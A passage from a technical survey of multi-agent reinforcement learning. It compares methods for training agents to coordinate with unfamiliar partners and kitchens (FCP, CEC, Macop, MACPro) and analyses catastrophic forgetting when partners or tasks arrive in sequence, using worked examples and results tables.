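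Yuan and colleagues' description fits MAZE less well, because MAZE discards the oldest partners in its archive. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, each generation produces five updated partners, so the whole archive can be replaced in four generations. MAZE still needs access to recent partners, because every generation it tests the archived and updated partners with all five current agents, in up to 125 pairings. Stored scores wouldn't be enough, because the agents have changed since the last test.

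All three methods also need the environment throughout training. FCP and MAZE use learning algorithms that train on episodes the current policies have just played, so older recordings are of little use to them. This is sensible when new episodes are very easy to generate, but if a partner or kitchen becomes unavailable, these methods have no substitute for the missing episodes.

Training can add partners one at a time and still keep the earlier ones available, as CoMeDi and ROTATE do. Difficulty arises when a new partner replaces an old one.

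### When the assumption is reasonable

In simulation, keeping old partners takes little storage. A policy network with a million adjustable numbers takes up about 4 megabytes, so 96 of them need about 400 megabytes. The assumption also covers only training partners, not the strangers an agent will meet later. FCP's main attraction is that it needs no people during training.

The argument about physical agents is therefore weaker than it seems. A robot may be able to cook in only one kitchen at a time, but its designer can train the policy beforehand in thousands of simulated kitchens at once. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 in parallel. Yuan and colleagues also used simulated games, where returning to an old task would have been easy. They banned retraining on old tasks as a rule of the experiment, which is useful for studying situations where those tasks really are unavailable.

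One such situation is training with people. A billion steps make about 1.9 million episodes if each lasts 540 steps, as in Strouse and colleagues' tests of FCP with other agents. If a person had played every episode and each had taken a minute, like the games in their human study, training would have required about 31,000 hours of play. Participants in that study earned an average of $10.74 for 20 games, so at the same rate per game, training a single ego agent would have cost about $1 million in pay. People may also object to having their behaviour recorded, and Strouse and colleagues mention privacy as another reason to train without human data.

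Artificial partners can also be unavailable for training. A company might let its warehouse robot work alongside a competitor's but refuse to share the robot's policy. That would rule out TrajeDi, which needs the robot's action probabilities, and using FCP would still require permission to play with the robot many times. A manufacturer might withdraw a robot from service or replace its software. Other partners appear only after the ego agent is in use, so its original training could not have included them.

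A generative model might replace some of the missing partners. Ni and colleagues list generative models among the ways to build a varied pool, since they can simulate an unlimited number of partners. But such a model can't be relied on to reproduce a convention missing from its training data, so it would be more useful for simulating old partners than new ones.

Even with every old partner in storage, retraining can become expensive. Suppose a new partner arrives each week, and the designer retrains the ego agent from scratch with everyone met so far, using e episodes per partner. After m weeks, the total is

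e · (1 + 2 + … + m) = e · m(m + 1)/2.

For 100 partners this is 5,050e episodes, while training with each new partner only once would take 100e. The number of stored policies grows only in proportion to m, so computing time is likely to become a problem long before storage does. Training only with the newest partner would save much of that time, if the ego agent could still work with the earlier ones afterwards.

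### A small example of forgetting

An agent with only two adjustable numbers can show why this is difficult. The agent chooses left or right. Partner A needs it to go left, and partner B needs it to go right. A cue x tells the agent who its partner is, with x = 1 for A and x = 0 for B. The agent's log-odds of going left are

b + wx, so the probability of left is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx)).

The number b affects behaviour with both partners, while w affects it only with A. Both start at 0, so the agent chooses at random at first. Suppose training adjusts both at the same rate, and practice with a partner stops at 95% success, which corresponds to log-odds of 3 for left or −3 for right.

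During practice with A, raising b and raising w help equally, so both rise to 1.5, and the agent succeeds with A 95% of the time. During practice with B, the cue is 0 and w has no effect, so only b changes, falling to −3. The agent now succeeds with B 95% of the time, but its log-odds with A are −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, so it succeeds with A only 18% of the time.

| Practice so far | b | w | Success with A | Success with B |
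|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 18% |
| A, then B | −3 | 1.5 | 18% | 95% |
| A, B, A | −0.75 | 3.75 | 95% | 68% |
| A, B, A, B | −3 | 3.75 | 68% | 95% |
| A and B together | −3 | 6 | 95% | 95% |

This is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. Partner A hasn't changed, and the agent can still tell which partner it has. The last row shows that a single pair of values for w and b can work for both partners. But when the agent practised with A alone, changing b worked just as well as changing w, so nothing pushed all the learning into w. Practice with B then overwrote b.

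The agent still forgets if it meets B first, but less than when it meets A first. Practice with B lowers b to −3 and leaves w at 0. Practice with A then raises both by 3, so b ends at 0 and success with B falls to 50%.

The middle rows show that it is enough for the partners to keep coming back, even if they are never present in the same episode or the same week. Each further round of A and B halves the distance between w and 6, so success with A after practice with B rises from 18% to 68%, then 87%, then 92%. Simultaneous access matters because it allows these corrections before success with either partner falls far.

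Recordings of A would work just as well as A in this example, because the right answer with A never changes and doesn't depend on anything else the agent does. In a long game, recordings would help less if the agent's new habits led to situations they don't contain.

An agent can do poorly with an earlier partner because it can't tell its partners apart, not because it has forgotten anything. Suppose the cue is missing, so that x is always 0. The agent can reach 95% with A by raising b to 3, but practice with B then lowers b to −3, and success with A drops to 5%. This drop is larger than before, but training on both partners together wouldn't help because, as in the repeated lever game, an agent that can't tell its partners apart averages 50% whatever it does.

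Training an agent on both partners together therefore helps identify why another agent fails after training on them in sequence. If the jointly trained agent does well but the other fails with the earlier partner, the cause is probably forgetting. If both agents fail, the partners may need opposite responses that the agent can't choose between. The network may also be too small or the training too short, so a failure of joint training doesn't prove that the conflict can't be resolved.

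### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

A designer can avoid depending on a partner population by training the agent only with itself and varying the environment instead. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, call this approach Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). Where FCP averages the return over partners in one environment, CEC maximises

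E over environments m of J(π, π; m),

the expected return when a single policy π plays both roles in a randomly generated environment. The only partner that has to stay available is the agent itself.

Jha and colleagues argue that population methods don't scale well because even a slight change to the task requires retraining. They first tested their alternative in a game where two agents earn a reward for moving to different goal squares. Self-play agents learned fixed conventions, such as one agent always going up and the other always going down. FCP agents adapted better to new partners, but failed when the goals and starting positions changed. CEC agents trained with random positions that excluded the standard arrangement. In that arrangement, CEC agents paired with partners from other CEC runs scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955, better than either of the other methods.

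CEC did worse when there were more conventions to choose from. In a version with two pairs of goals, which has four good strategies instead of two, its cross-play score in the standard arrangement fell to 0.40. FCP scored 0.25 and self-play 0.08, although both had trained in that arrangement.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and places onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, with at least one of each within reach so that every kitchen is usable. It also chooses new starting positions for the cooks and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. The simulator runs at up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so the 3 billion training steps can finish in about five hours.

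CEC agents from different runs did better together in the five standard kitchens than FCP or self-play agents, although only the FCP and self-play agents had trained there. CEC agents also beat E3T. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. Agents that see only one kitchen can learn to walk to a particular square and press a button, which doesn't work in a kitchen where the pots are in different places.

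Calling the five standard kitchens unseen slightly overstates how new they were to the agents. The generator used their walls during training, and excluded a kitchen only if its onions, plates, pots and serving counters were in the same places as in a test kitchen. The results are good evidence that CEC agents can cope with rearranged equipment, but weaker evidence that they can cope with unfamiliar floor plans. The rules and rewards were also the same in every kitchen.

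Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored significantly higher with them than FCP agents did (p < 0.001), but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. Participants nevertheless rated CEC agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and CEC agents collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents get out of people's way and adapt to their plans, which can lower the score when a person's plan is poor. Scores were still rising when training stopped, so the agents might have improved with more training.

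CEC seems to help with new partners because constant changes in the environment prevent the agent from relying on a fixed routine. In Counter Circuit, an agent from one self-play run learned to circle the kitchen clockwise and an agent from another run learned to circle it anticlockwise, so they got in each other's way. A CEC agent could work with both. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar states cause many failures in Overcooked.

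But varying the environment doesn't remove all conventions. Zhang and colleagues found that CEC agents from different runs still disagreed about what to do in certain situations in Counter Circuit, and that the agents did badly with new partners in the game of reaching a shared goal. They therefore developed Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains an ego agent with varied partners as well as varied environments. CECP first trains partners by CEC and saves early, middle and late copies of each. The ego agent then plays with a frozen copy in a newly generated kitchen, and also learns to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner does.

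Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two by adding E3T's partly random partner to CEC, but this reduced the cross-play score in the standard kitchens from 131 to 28. They thought the noisy partner made learning harder and that a larger network and longer training might be needed. CECP was more successful, scoring significantly higher in games with 73 people than CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and another method for adapting to partners. The comparison didn't include E3T, which had beaten CEC in the earlier human study.

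Partner variety alone doesn't explain CECP's success. Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the standard kitchens. The CECP population averaged 0.30, about the same as FCP's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. But CECP's partners could play in any generated kitchen, while the other methods' partners could play only in the kitchen where they had trained. A designer who wants to vary both partners and environments therefore needs partners that remain available and competent in every environment, which is more than either FCP or CEC requires.

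CEC relies much more heavily than FCP on access to environments, because its generator has to be able to produce every kind of kitchen throughout training. This is easy in a simulator but impossible for a robot that learns in one real home after another. CEC doesn't need to return to any particular kitchen, though. Three billion steps amount to roughly 10 million episodes, enough to see only about one in ten billion of the possible kitchens.

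Jha and colleagues' results suggest that agents get worse in new kitchens when their training stops varying. They gave copies of a CEC agent 100 million more steps of self-play, only about 3% of the original training, with each copy in just one of the standard kitchens. The extra training improved the agents' cross-play scores in the standard kitchens but made them worse than the original agent in the 100 new ones.

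## What happens when partners arrive one after another

When earlier partners can't return, a designer needs to know how much the ego agent forgets and whether a different training method would help. Of the two main experiments on this question, one takes partners from a fixed pool of Hanabi agents, and the other keeps generating new partners that the ego agent can't yet work with.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

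Suppose an agent trains with three partners in turn. After each stage, the designer tests it with all three, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Trained so far | Score with partner 1 | Score with partner 2 | Score with partner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Partners 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Let a(i, j) be the score with partner j just after training with partner i, and let T be the number of partners. Researchers summarise a table like this in four ways:

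- The average score is the mean of the bottom row, (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j). Here it is 0.63.
- Forgetting is the drop from the best earlier score with a partner to the final score, averaged over every partner except the last: 1/(T − 1) Σⱼ [maxᵢ a(i, j) − a(T, j)], where i runs over the stages before the last. The agent has lost 0.1 with partner 1 and 0.5 with partner 2, so forgetting is 0.30.
- Backward transfer is the change since the agent finished training with a partner: 1/(T − 1) Σⱼ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], again without the last partner. This gives +0.1 for partner 1 and −0.5 for partner 2, or −0.20 on average.
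- Forward transfer is the effect of earlier practice on later partners.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) equates forgetting with negative backward transfer. But the two figures differ here because practice with partner 2 improved play with partner 1 from 0.6 to 0.8, and only forgetting includes the later loss of that gain.

Papers also calculate these measures differently. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* averages backward transfer over all stages after the first. In the example, it is +0.20 after the second stage and −0.20 after the third, so the average is zero, even though the agent has lost more than half its score with partner 2. For forward transfer, the same paper compares the agent's score after training with a partner to the score of an agent trained from scratch with that partner. If an agent trained from scratch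 would score 0.85 with partner 3, forward transfer to that partner is −0.05, meaning that earlier training lowered the agent's score. Nekoei and colleagues instead measure forward transfer as the average score with partners the agent has not yet trained with, which is 0.25 after the first stage and 0.40 after the second.

An agent that never learns anything also has low forgetting, so low forgetting isn't always a good sign. Adding (T − 1)/T times forgetting to the average score helps check for this. The sum is the average of the agent's best earlier score with each of the first T − 1 partners and its final score with the last one. In the example, this peak average is 0.63 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.83.

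### Replay and weight consolidation

The two standard remedies are replay, which keeps some of the agent's old experience, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In replay, the designer stores part of the agent's experience with each partner and mixes it into later training. Nekoei and colleagues combine a batch of experience with the current partner and a batch drawn equally from all earlier partners. If the two batches are the same size, an agent training with its fifth partner gets an eighth of its examples from each of the four earlier ones. A related method, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), uses the old experience only to check each change to the agent's weights. It calculates which change would help with the current partner and which would help with the earlier ones. If the two conflict, it removes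 the part of the first change that would hurt play with the earlier partners on average.

EWC doesn't need recordings during later training. After the agent finishes with a partner, EWC estimates how important each weight was, using a statistical measure called Fisher information. With the next partner, the agent minimises

loss with the current partner + (μ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²,

where θⱼ is the current value of weight j, θⱼ* is its value at the end of the previous stage, Fⱼ is its estimated importance, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights become hard to change, while the rest remain free to learn. The offline version keeps a separate set of importance values for every partner, so its penalties grow with the length of the sequence. The online version combines them into a single set.

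The agent with two adjustable numbers, b and w, shows a weakness of this penalty. After practice with partner A, both numbers were 1.5 and mattered equally for success with A. Practice with partner B leaves w unchanged and pushes b down, while the penalty resists the change in b. The most even compromise is b = −0.75, which gives 68% success with each partner. Yet b = −3 and w = 6 would give 95% with both. Training with EWC misses this solution because the penalty treats each number separately and doesn't account for the fact that raising w would make up for lowering b. Training would find it with a penalty that included how every pair of weights works together, but a network with a million weights would need a trillion such values.

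Replay finds the better solution in this example. Whenever practice with B lowers b, training on the recordings of A raises both numbers again, until w is large enough for both partners. Replay requires storing old experience and spending training time on it.

### Five Hanabi partners in sequence

Nekoei and colleagues compared these remedies in a test they call Lifelong Hanabi. They first trained a pool of more than 100 agents by self-play, using ten combinations of training methods and five network designs. They then chose one agent from the pool, the ego agent, and trained it further with five others, one at a time. The partners did not learn during this stage.

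The ego agent had learned by independent Q-learning, in which each player separately estimates the return from each action. In the hard setting, its partners were four agents trained with value decomposition networks, which split the team's estimated return between the players, and one trained by independent Q-learning. Two of the five had also used Other-Play. Nekoei and colleagues chose partners that scored poorly with each other and with the ego agent, so each new partner required the ego agent to change how it played.

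The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, had a large effect. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight. The table shows the results after the fifth partner, averaged over five runs, with Hanabi's 25-point scale rescaled to 0 to 1. The peak averages can be calculated from the other two figures.

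| Training | Adam: average | Adam: forgetting | Adam: peak | SGD: average | SGD: forgetting | SGD: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| EWC, offline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| EWC, online | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
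| All partners together | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With Adam, plain sequential training scored 0.39 and joint training with all five partners scored 0.70, a gap of almost 8 points on Hanabi's own scale. Online EWC closed about half of this gap. Replay closed only a sixth of it, although it forgot slightly less than online EWC, because the agent with replay hadn't learned to play as well with its partners in the first place, as the peak averages show. Replay divides each update between old and new partners, which may have slowed its learning.

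With SGD, joint training scored 0.50 and plain sequential training scored 0.52. The gap closed because the sequential agent scored 0.13 higher than with Adam and the jointly trained agent scored 0.20 lower. The SGD agents forgot little partly because they had learned much less, so these results don't show that SGD solves forgetting. Among the sequential methods, replay with SGD had both the lowest forgetting and the lowest peak average.

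The peak averages suggest that an agent could do better than joint training, which Nekoei and colleagues call an upper bound. Plain sequential training with Adam reached a peak average of 0.87 before forgetting. A designer who saved a copy of the agent after each stage, and always knew which copy to use, could have scored 0.87 with the same five partners. The jointly trained agent may have been unable to tell its partners apart quickly enough, or may have needed more training. Either way, forgetting explains only part of the difficulty, and recognising the partner could matter about as much as remembering how to play with it.

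The agent quickly regained some of its lost skill. In a few-shot test, it made 50 updates with a partner before they played the scored games. This raised the score of plain sequential training with Adam from 0.39 to 0.52, of online EWC from 0.55 to 0.63, and of joint training from 0.70 to 0.77. With SGD, the same practice changed no score by more than 0.01. Adam therefore made the agent both adapt and forget quickly. Updates beyond the first 50 helped little.

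EWC worked much better with a strong penalty than with a weak one. Replay improved as its memory grew from about 2,000 to 32,000 stored items per partner. In a longer sequence of ten partners, replaying the experiences that the agent had predicted worst worked better than choosing them uniformly or by the size of the reward.

When the agent began training with a new partner, its scores with partners it hadn't yet met usually rose, then fell as training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned something general and then became too specialised. If so, spending less time with each partner might help the agent work with later partners and with those it never trained with. The partners came in random order, and the experiment didn't test how much the order mattered. Preliminary attempts with partners that also kept learning proved extremely difficult.

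### Hanabi partners the agent had never met

Training with a sequence of partners might also prepare an agent for strangers. Nekoei and colleagues tested this with 20 unseen agents from the pool, without any practice. Eight of these had learned by the same methods as the ego agent or its training partners, and the other 12 by methods that the ego agent had never encountered. The scores are out of 25:

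| Training | Self-play | Others from the same method | 20 unseen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.85 | 7.70 | 14.60 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 24.14 | 10.10 | 16.09 |
| SAD, prediction task | 23.57 | 20.97 | 18.51 |
| SAD, prediction task, Other-Play | 23.40 | 21.23 | 17.77 |
| Sequential partners with replay | 20.91 | 15.73 | 16.32 |
| Sequential partners with replay, after the prediction task | 22.34 | 20.90 | 19.17 |
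| All partners together | 20.93 | 16.05 | 17.88 |

Sequential training with replay raised the ego agent's score with unseen partners from 8.23 to 16.32 and lowered its self-play score by about 3 points. The starting agent had the lowest cross-play score of those trained by independent Q-learning, so it had more room to improve than the others. Its final score with unseen partners was about the same as that of SAD plus Other-Play, which requires knowledge of the game's symmetries.

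The agent that scored highest with strangers, at 19.17, had already trained on the prediction task. Sequential training added only 1.33 points to its score, so most of its success came from the earlier training. Learning to predict the cards in its own hand also requires someone to supply the correct answers. However, the comparison put the sequential agents at a disadvantage, because for each self-play method the table shows the agent that did best with these same 20 test agents. An average SAD agent scored only 8.40 with them, and an average agent with SAD and the prediction task scored 17.01.

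Joint training scored 17.88 with unseen partners, against 16.32 for sequential training from the same kind of starting agent. That gap is fairly small given that sequential training never returned to an earlier partner, though replay still kept recordings of all of them. Among the sequential methods, replay with SGD improved most with unseen partners, despite having the lowest peak average with its own partners. An agent that learns its partners' habits less thoroughly may work better with new partners.

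### Generating partners the agent can't work with

In Lifelong Hanabi, someone has to choose the partners in advance and may leave out an important convention. Macop, the method from *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, instead alternates between generating a small population of new partners and training the ego agent with each of them in turn. Once the ego agent has moved on from a partner, it can't train with that partner again.

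A population usually has four members. In each round, Macop trains them to maximise

average self-play return + 0.1 × diversity − 0.1 × average return with the ego agent.

The first term keeps the partners competent, the second makes their action probabilities differ, and the third rewards them for being incompatible with the ego agent. By the same reasoning as in LIPO, a new partner must differ from the earlier ones if it scores low with an agent that works well with all of them.

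Macop then chooses among the four old partners and their four newly trained versions. It removes the two with the lowest self-play returns, then the two that work best with the ego agent. The remaining four become the next partners in the sequence. This selection removes incompetent partners, but saboteurs could pass both tests.

The ego agent's network has shared layers, which process its observations, and several policy heads, separate output layers that turn the result into a choice of action. Macop adds a head for each new partner and freezes it after training with that partner. The shared layers keep changing, which could break the frozen heads. Macop therefore penalises the average distance between the shared layers' current weights and the copies it saved with each earlier head. Unlike EWC, this penalty gives every shared weight equal importance. When *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*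 removed parts of the method in two scenarios, dropping this penalty hurt performance the most, so freezing the heads was not enough on its own.

To limit the number of heads, Macop tests the old heads with the new partner as well. It keeps the new head only if

(new head's return − best old head's return) / best old head's return ≥ λ.

If the best old head scores 0.80 and the new one scores 0.84, the improvement is 5%. The experiments used λ = 0, so even the smallest improvement was enough to add another head. Each score was estimated from a limited number of episodes, so some heads could have been added by chance.

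### When the search stops

After each round, Macop generates the next population of partners and divides the ego agent's lowest return with any of them by their average self-play return. Training ends when the ratio is at least 0.5. Suppose the new partners earn an average of 0.8 with their own companions, and the ego agent earns 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 with them. The ratio is 0.45/0.8 = 0.56, so training stops.

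This is a lenient standard, because the ego agent can stop learning while it still earns little more than half of what a partner's own companion would. The end of the search shows only that this search, with its limited training time, has stopped finding partners below the threshold. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* describes it as evidence that training has covered the whole space of partner policies, but an unusual convention that is hard to learn could easily remain undiscovered.

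One Predator-Prey run shows both the value of the search and the weakness of the stopping rule. Two predators have to catch one of three prey together, so the ego agent must pursue whichever prey its partner chooses. Three of the first four partners specialised in the first prey and one in the second, but none pursued the third. The ego agent kept two heads, one for each of the first two prey. In the second round, Macop found a partner that hunted the third prey, and the ego agent added a third head.

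The ratio was already above 0.5 in the second round, but Macop requires at least four rounds in this game. The run ended after seven rounds with 28 partner groups and 10 heads. The game has only three prey, so some heads may reflect different ways of chasing the same prey, but the zero threshold for new heads probably also raised the number.

### Choosing a head by trial and error

To choose a head for an unfamiliar partner, Macop first plays trial episodes with each one. It then plays the scored games with the head that had the highest average return. This makes Macop a few-shot rather than a zero-shot method. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* acknowledges this and suggests that future versions could recognise partners from context instead.

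Trials take little time in a simulator, but a person would have to sit through them. Trying each of ten heads once would take ten games, and the person would probably have a badly matched teammate in most of them. One game per head would also be an unreliable test if returns vary much from game to game.

The main experiment covered two scenarios in each of four games. Besides Level-Based Foraging, Predator-Prey and StarCraft, it included Cooperative Navigation, in which agents have to spread out so that each landmark has one agent nearby. The scores are relative to plain sequential training with Macop's partners, which counts as 1.00:

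| Scenario | Macop | "TrajeDi" | LIPO | FCP | One head | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, one item | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Foraging, four items | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Three prey | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Five prey | 2.14 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| Two landmarks | 1.66 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| Three landmarks | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
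| StarCraft, first scenario | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| StarCraft, second scenario | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.81 |

Macop had the highest average, about 13% above the next-best method, and no method significantly beat it in any scenario. It lost this advantage when it picked a head at random instead of using trials, scoring 0.3% below plain sequential training. A version with one head averaged only 1.09, even though it kept the penalty on changes to the network. This fits the Hanabi results, where saved specialists would have done better than any single policy if the agent had known which one to use.

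The comparison favours Macop in several ways. FCP, LIPO and "TrajeDi" each trained one policy and had no trial episodes for choosing between alternatives. The test partners came from all four methods, so the Macop agent met some of its own training partners again. The other three methods generated six partner groups each. If the three-prey test included all of these and the 28 Macop groups from the run above, about 60% of the test partners came from Macop. Macop's ego agent in that run also trained for 4.2 million steps, at 150,000 steps per group, while FCP's trained for 1 million. These advantages could account for much of a 13% lead.

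The "TrajeDi" baseline also differs from the method Lupu and colleagues introduced. It uses a per-state divergence like MAZE's instead of comparing trajectories. Like the version in ZSC-Eval, it also trains the ego agent only after the partners are finished. Macop's lead over this baseline is therefore weak evidence about the original TrajeDi.

The cross-play comparison has the same limitation, but it does show that Macop's search finds partner groups that cooperate poorly with each other, as intended. In the foraging scenario with four items, one in each corner, Macop's groups scored clearly worse when paired with each other than with their own companions. The "TrajeDi" groups did almost as well with each other as in self-play, which suggests that they had mostly learned compatible habits. Increasing the "TrajeDi" population from 1 to as many as 15 groups improved the ego agent at first,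 but its performance levelled off well below Macop's. The earlier experiments with BRDiv in a similar four-corner game support the same conclusion.

### How much Macop forgets

The returns table can't show which method remembers best, partly because the EWC agent trained with "TrajeDi" partners instead of Macop's. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* therefore also trained four kinds of agent on the same fixed sequence of partners, which combined the groups from all the methods. The replay method was CLEAR, which divides its memory evenly between earlier partners. These are the backward transfer scores, in units of return, so the rows are not comparable with each other:

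| Scenario | Macop | Replay (CLEAR) | EWC | Plain sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, four items | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| Three prey | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| Three landmarks | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| StarCraft, first scenario | −0.02 | −0.50 | −1.02 | −1.24 |

Macop forgot almost nothing on average. Replay did about as well in the first two scenarios but not in the last two. This measure averages over the whole sequence, so gains at one stage can offset losses at another, as in the three-partner example. Still, Macop's values were close to zero in all four scenarios while plain training lost heavily, which is good evidence that the heads and the penalty on the shared layers protect earlier skills.

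EWC was only slightly better than plain sequential training here, but in Hanabi online EWC was the best sequential method with the Adam optimizer. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since Nekoei and colleagues found that it strongly affected the results. The games and the versions of EWC also differed, so neither experiment shows how well EWC works with sequential partners in general.

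None of the methods clearly helped the agent learn new partners faster in these games, though remembering earlier partners is valuable in itself. Macop's forward transfer ranged from −0.16 in the three-prey scenario to 0.10 with three landmarks, and most of the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Generating a policy from the partner's identity

Guan and colleagues' method, Concord, takes a different approach to the problem of choosing a head. A recognition module produces a description of the current partner, and a second network uses it to generate the ego agent's policy. The second network is a hypernetwork, meaning that its output is a set of weights for another network:

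θ = H(z),

where z describes the partner, H is the hypernetwork, and θ is the set of weights that the policy will use. Two partners with similar descriptions can receive similar policies, so the agent can reuse what it learned with one of them when it meets the other. With separate heads, it has to pick one of the policies it already has.

For the agent with two adjustable numbers, a hypernetwork could output b = 3 for partner A and b = −3 for partner B. The agent would then succeed with each partner 95% of the time. But the hypernetwork also has weights, and training it to produce the right policy for B could change its output for A. Generating a policy from a partner's identity therefore doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Guan et al. designed the identification mechanism both to protect earlier knowledge and to encourage transfer to new partners.

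As with the missing cue, an agent that fails to recognise a partner could appear to have forgotten how to work with it. A designer could tell the two problems apart by manually giving the agent the correct description of the partner. If the score recovers, the agent still knew how to work with the partner but had failed to recognise it.

Guan et al. chose sequential training because people tend to arrive one at a time, and it can be impractical to keep calling them back. They report that Concord outperformed several baselines in various games, both with artificial stand-ins for people and with real participants. These results are the most direct evidence that sequential training can produce agents that work with people. However, better scores with people could come from adapting quickly to the current person as well as from remembering earlier ones. Separating the two would require participants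 to return after the agent had trained with others. Even then, the participants' habits might have changed, so a lower score would not prove that the agent had forgotten.

*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that assist simulated people over long periods. The simulated people have psychological traits and long-term intentions, and they give the robot continuous feedback. The robot learns their traits and what they intend in different contexts, and adjusts its help accordingly. Such a robot needs to update what it has learned about a person as their plans change, so protecting all of that knowledge would be a mistake. The partners in Lifelong Hanabi and Macop are fixed, so old knowledge never becomes outdated and those experiments can't measure the harm from keeping outdated knowledge.

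## What happens when the environment or goal changes over time

A team's tasks may change even when its members stay the same. For example, a kitchen may have a new layout, food may appear in different places, or the team may fight with eight units instead of five. In most experiments on this kind of change, researchers train the whole team together on one task after another, then test the same team on every task so far. High scores show that the team can still do the tasks it has learned, but not that any member could work with an unseen teammate.

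Suppose a team plays the two-lever game first in a red room and then in a blue one. It might settle on the left lever in the red room and the right lever in the blue one, and remember both perfectly. A player from another training run would still match the team's choice only half the time in either room.

### How MACPro measures the similarity of tasks

MACPro, by Yuan and colleagues, gives similar tasks the same policy head and different tasks separate heads. To measure similarity, it uses a trajectory encoder, a network that turns the sequence of states in an episode into a task code of 32 numbers. For each step t, the encoder produces an estimate of the code, μₜ, and a variance, σₜ², which is small when the estimate is precise. It then combines the estimates so that precise ones count for more:

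μ = Σₜ (μₜ / σₜ²) / Σₜ (1 / σₜ²).

For example, if one step gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1 and another gives 6 with variance 3, the combined estimate is 3, while a plain average would be 4.

The encoder trains on two objectives. In the first, a second network uses the code to help predict the next state, the agents' next observations and the reward, so the code has to contain information about how the task works. The second makes the codes of episodes from the same task more similar and those from different tasks less similar. Both objectives use stored trajectories from earlier tasks, so the encoder learns by replay, although the policy doesn't.

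Because the encoder receives only states, it can miss some changes of goal. In foraging, the state includes the food's position. But if customers started ordering tomato soup and the state didn't include their orders, cooks who stuck to their onion routine would produce the same states as before, so the encoder would produce the same code.

### When MACPro adds a policy head

Each head has 32 stored trajectories. When a new task arrives, the team plays 32 episodes of it with every existing head. For each head k, MACPro finds the centre of the stored codes and calculates two averages: the stored codes' distance from the centre, lₖ, and the new codes' distance from it, l′ₖ. It picks the head with the smallest l′ₖ and reuses that head if

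l′ₖ ≤ 1.5 lₖ.

The team adds a new head if the new codes lie too much farther from the centre of the stored codes than the stored codes do. For example, if the stored codes lie 2 units from their centre on average, the team reuses the head when the new codes average 2.8 units from that centre, but adds a new one when they average 3.5.

This rule can miss a suitable head because it tests only the closest one. Suppose head A's own codes lie an average of 1 unit from its centre, and head B's lie an average of 2 units from its centre. If the new codes lie 1.8 units from A's centre and 2.4 units from B's, B would pass the test. But MACPro tests only A, which fails, so MACPro adds an unnecessary head.

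Macop trains a new head before deciding whether to keep it, while MACPro decides whether to reuse an existing head before any training on the new task. Deciding earlier saves work, but two tasks with similar trajectories may still need different policies. A reused head also continues to train, so if the tasks differ in important ways, training on the new one can overwrite what the head learned from the old one.

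Like Macop, MACPro penalises changes to the shared layers below the heads:

α Σᵢ ‖φᵢ − φᵢ*‖,

where φᵢ stands for the current weights of agent i's shared layers and φᵢ* for their values at the end of the previous task. In Predator-Prey, α = 500 worked best. A penalty that is too weak allows forgetting, while one that is too strong prevents the team from learning the new task.

### Choosing a head from local observations

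The trajectory encoder needs the full state, which the agents can't see after training. Each agent therefore also trains a local encoder to produce the same code from that agent's observations alone.

At test time, the team first plays 20 probing episodes, each with a randomly chosen head. Each agent then compares its 20 local codes with the centres of the stored codes and picks the head whose centre is closest to any of its own codes. Unlike Macop's trial games, this requires no reward signal.

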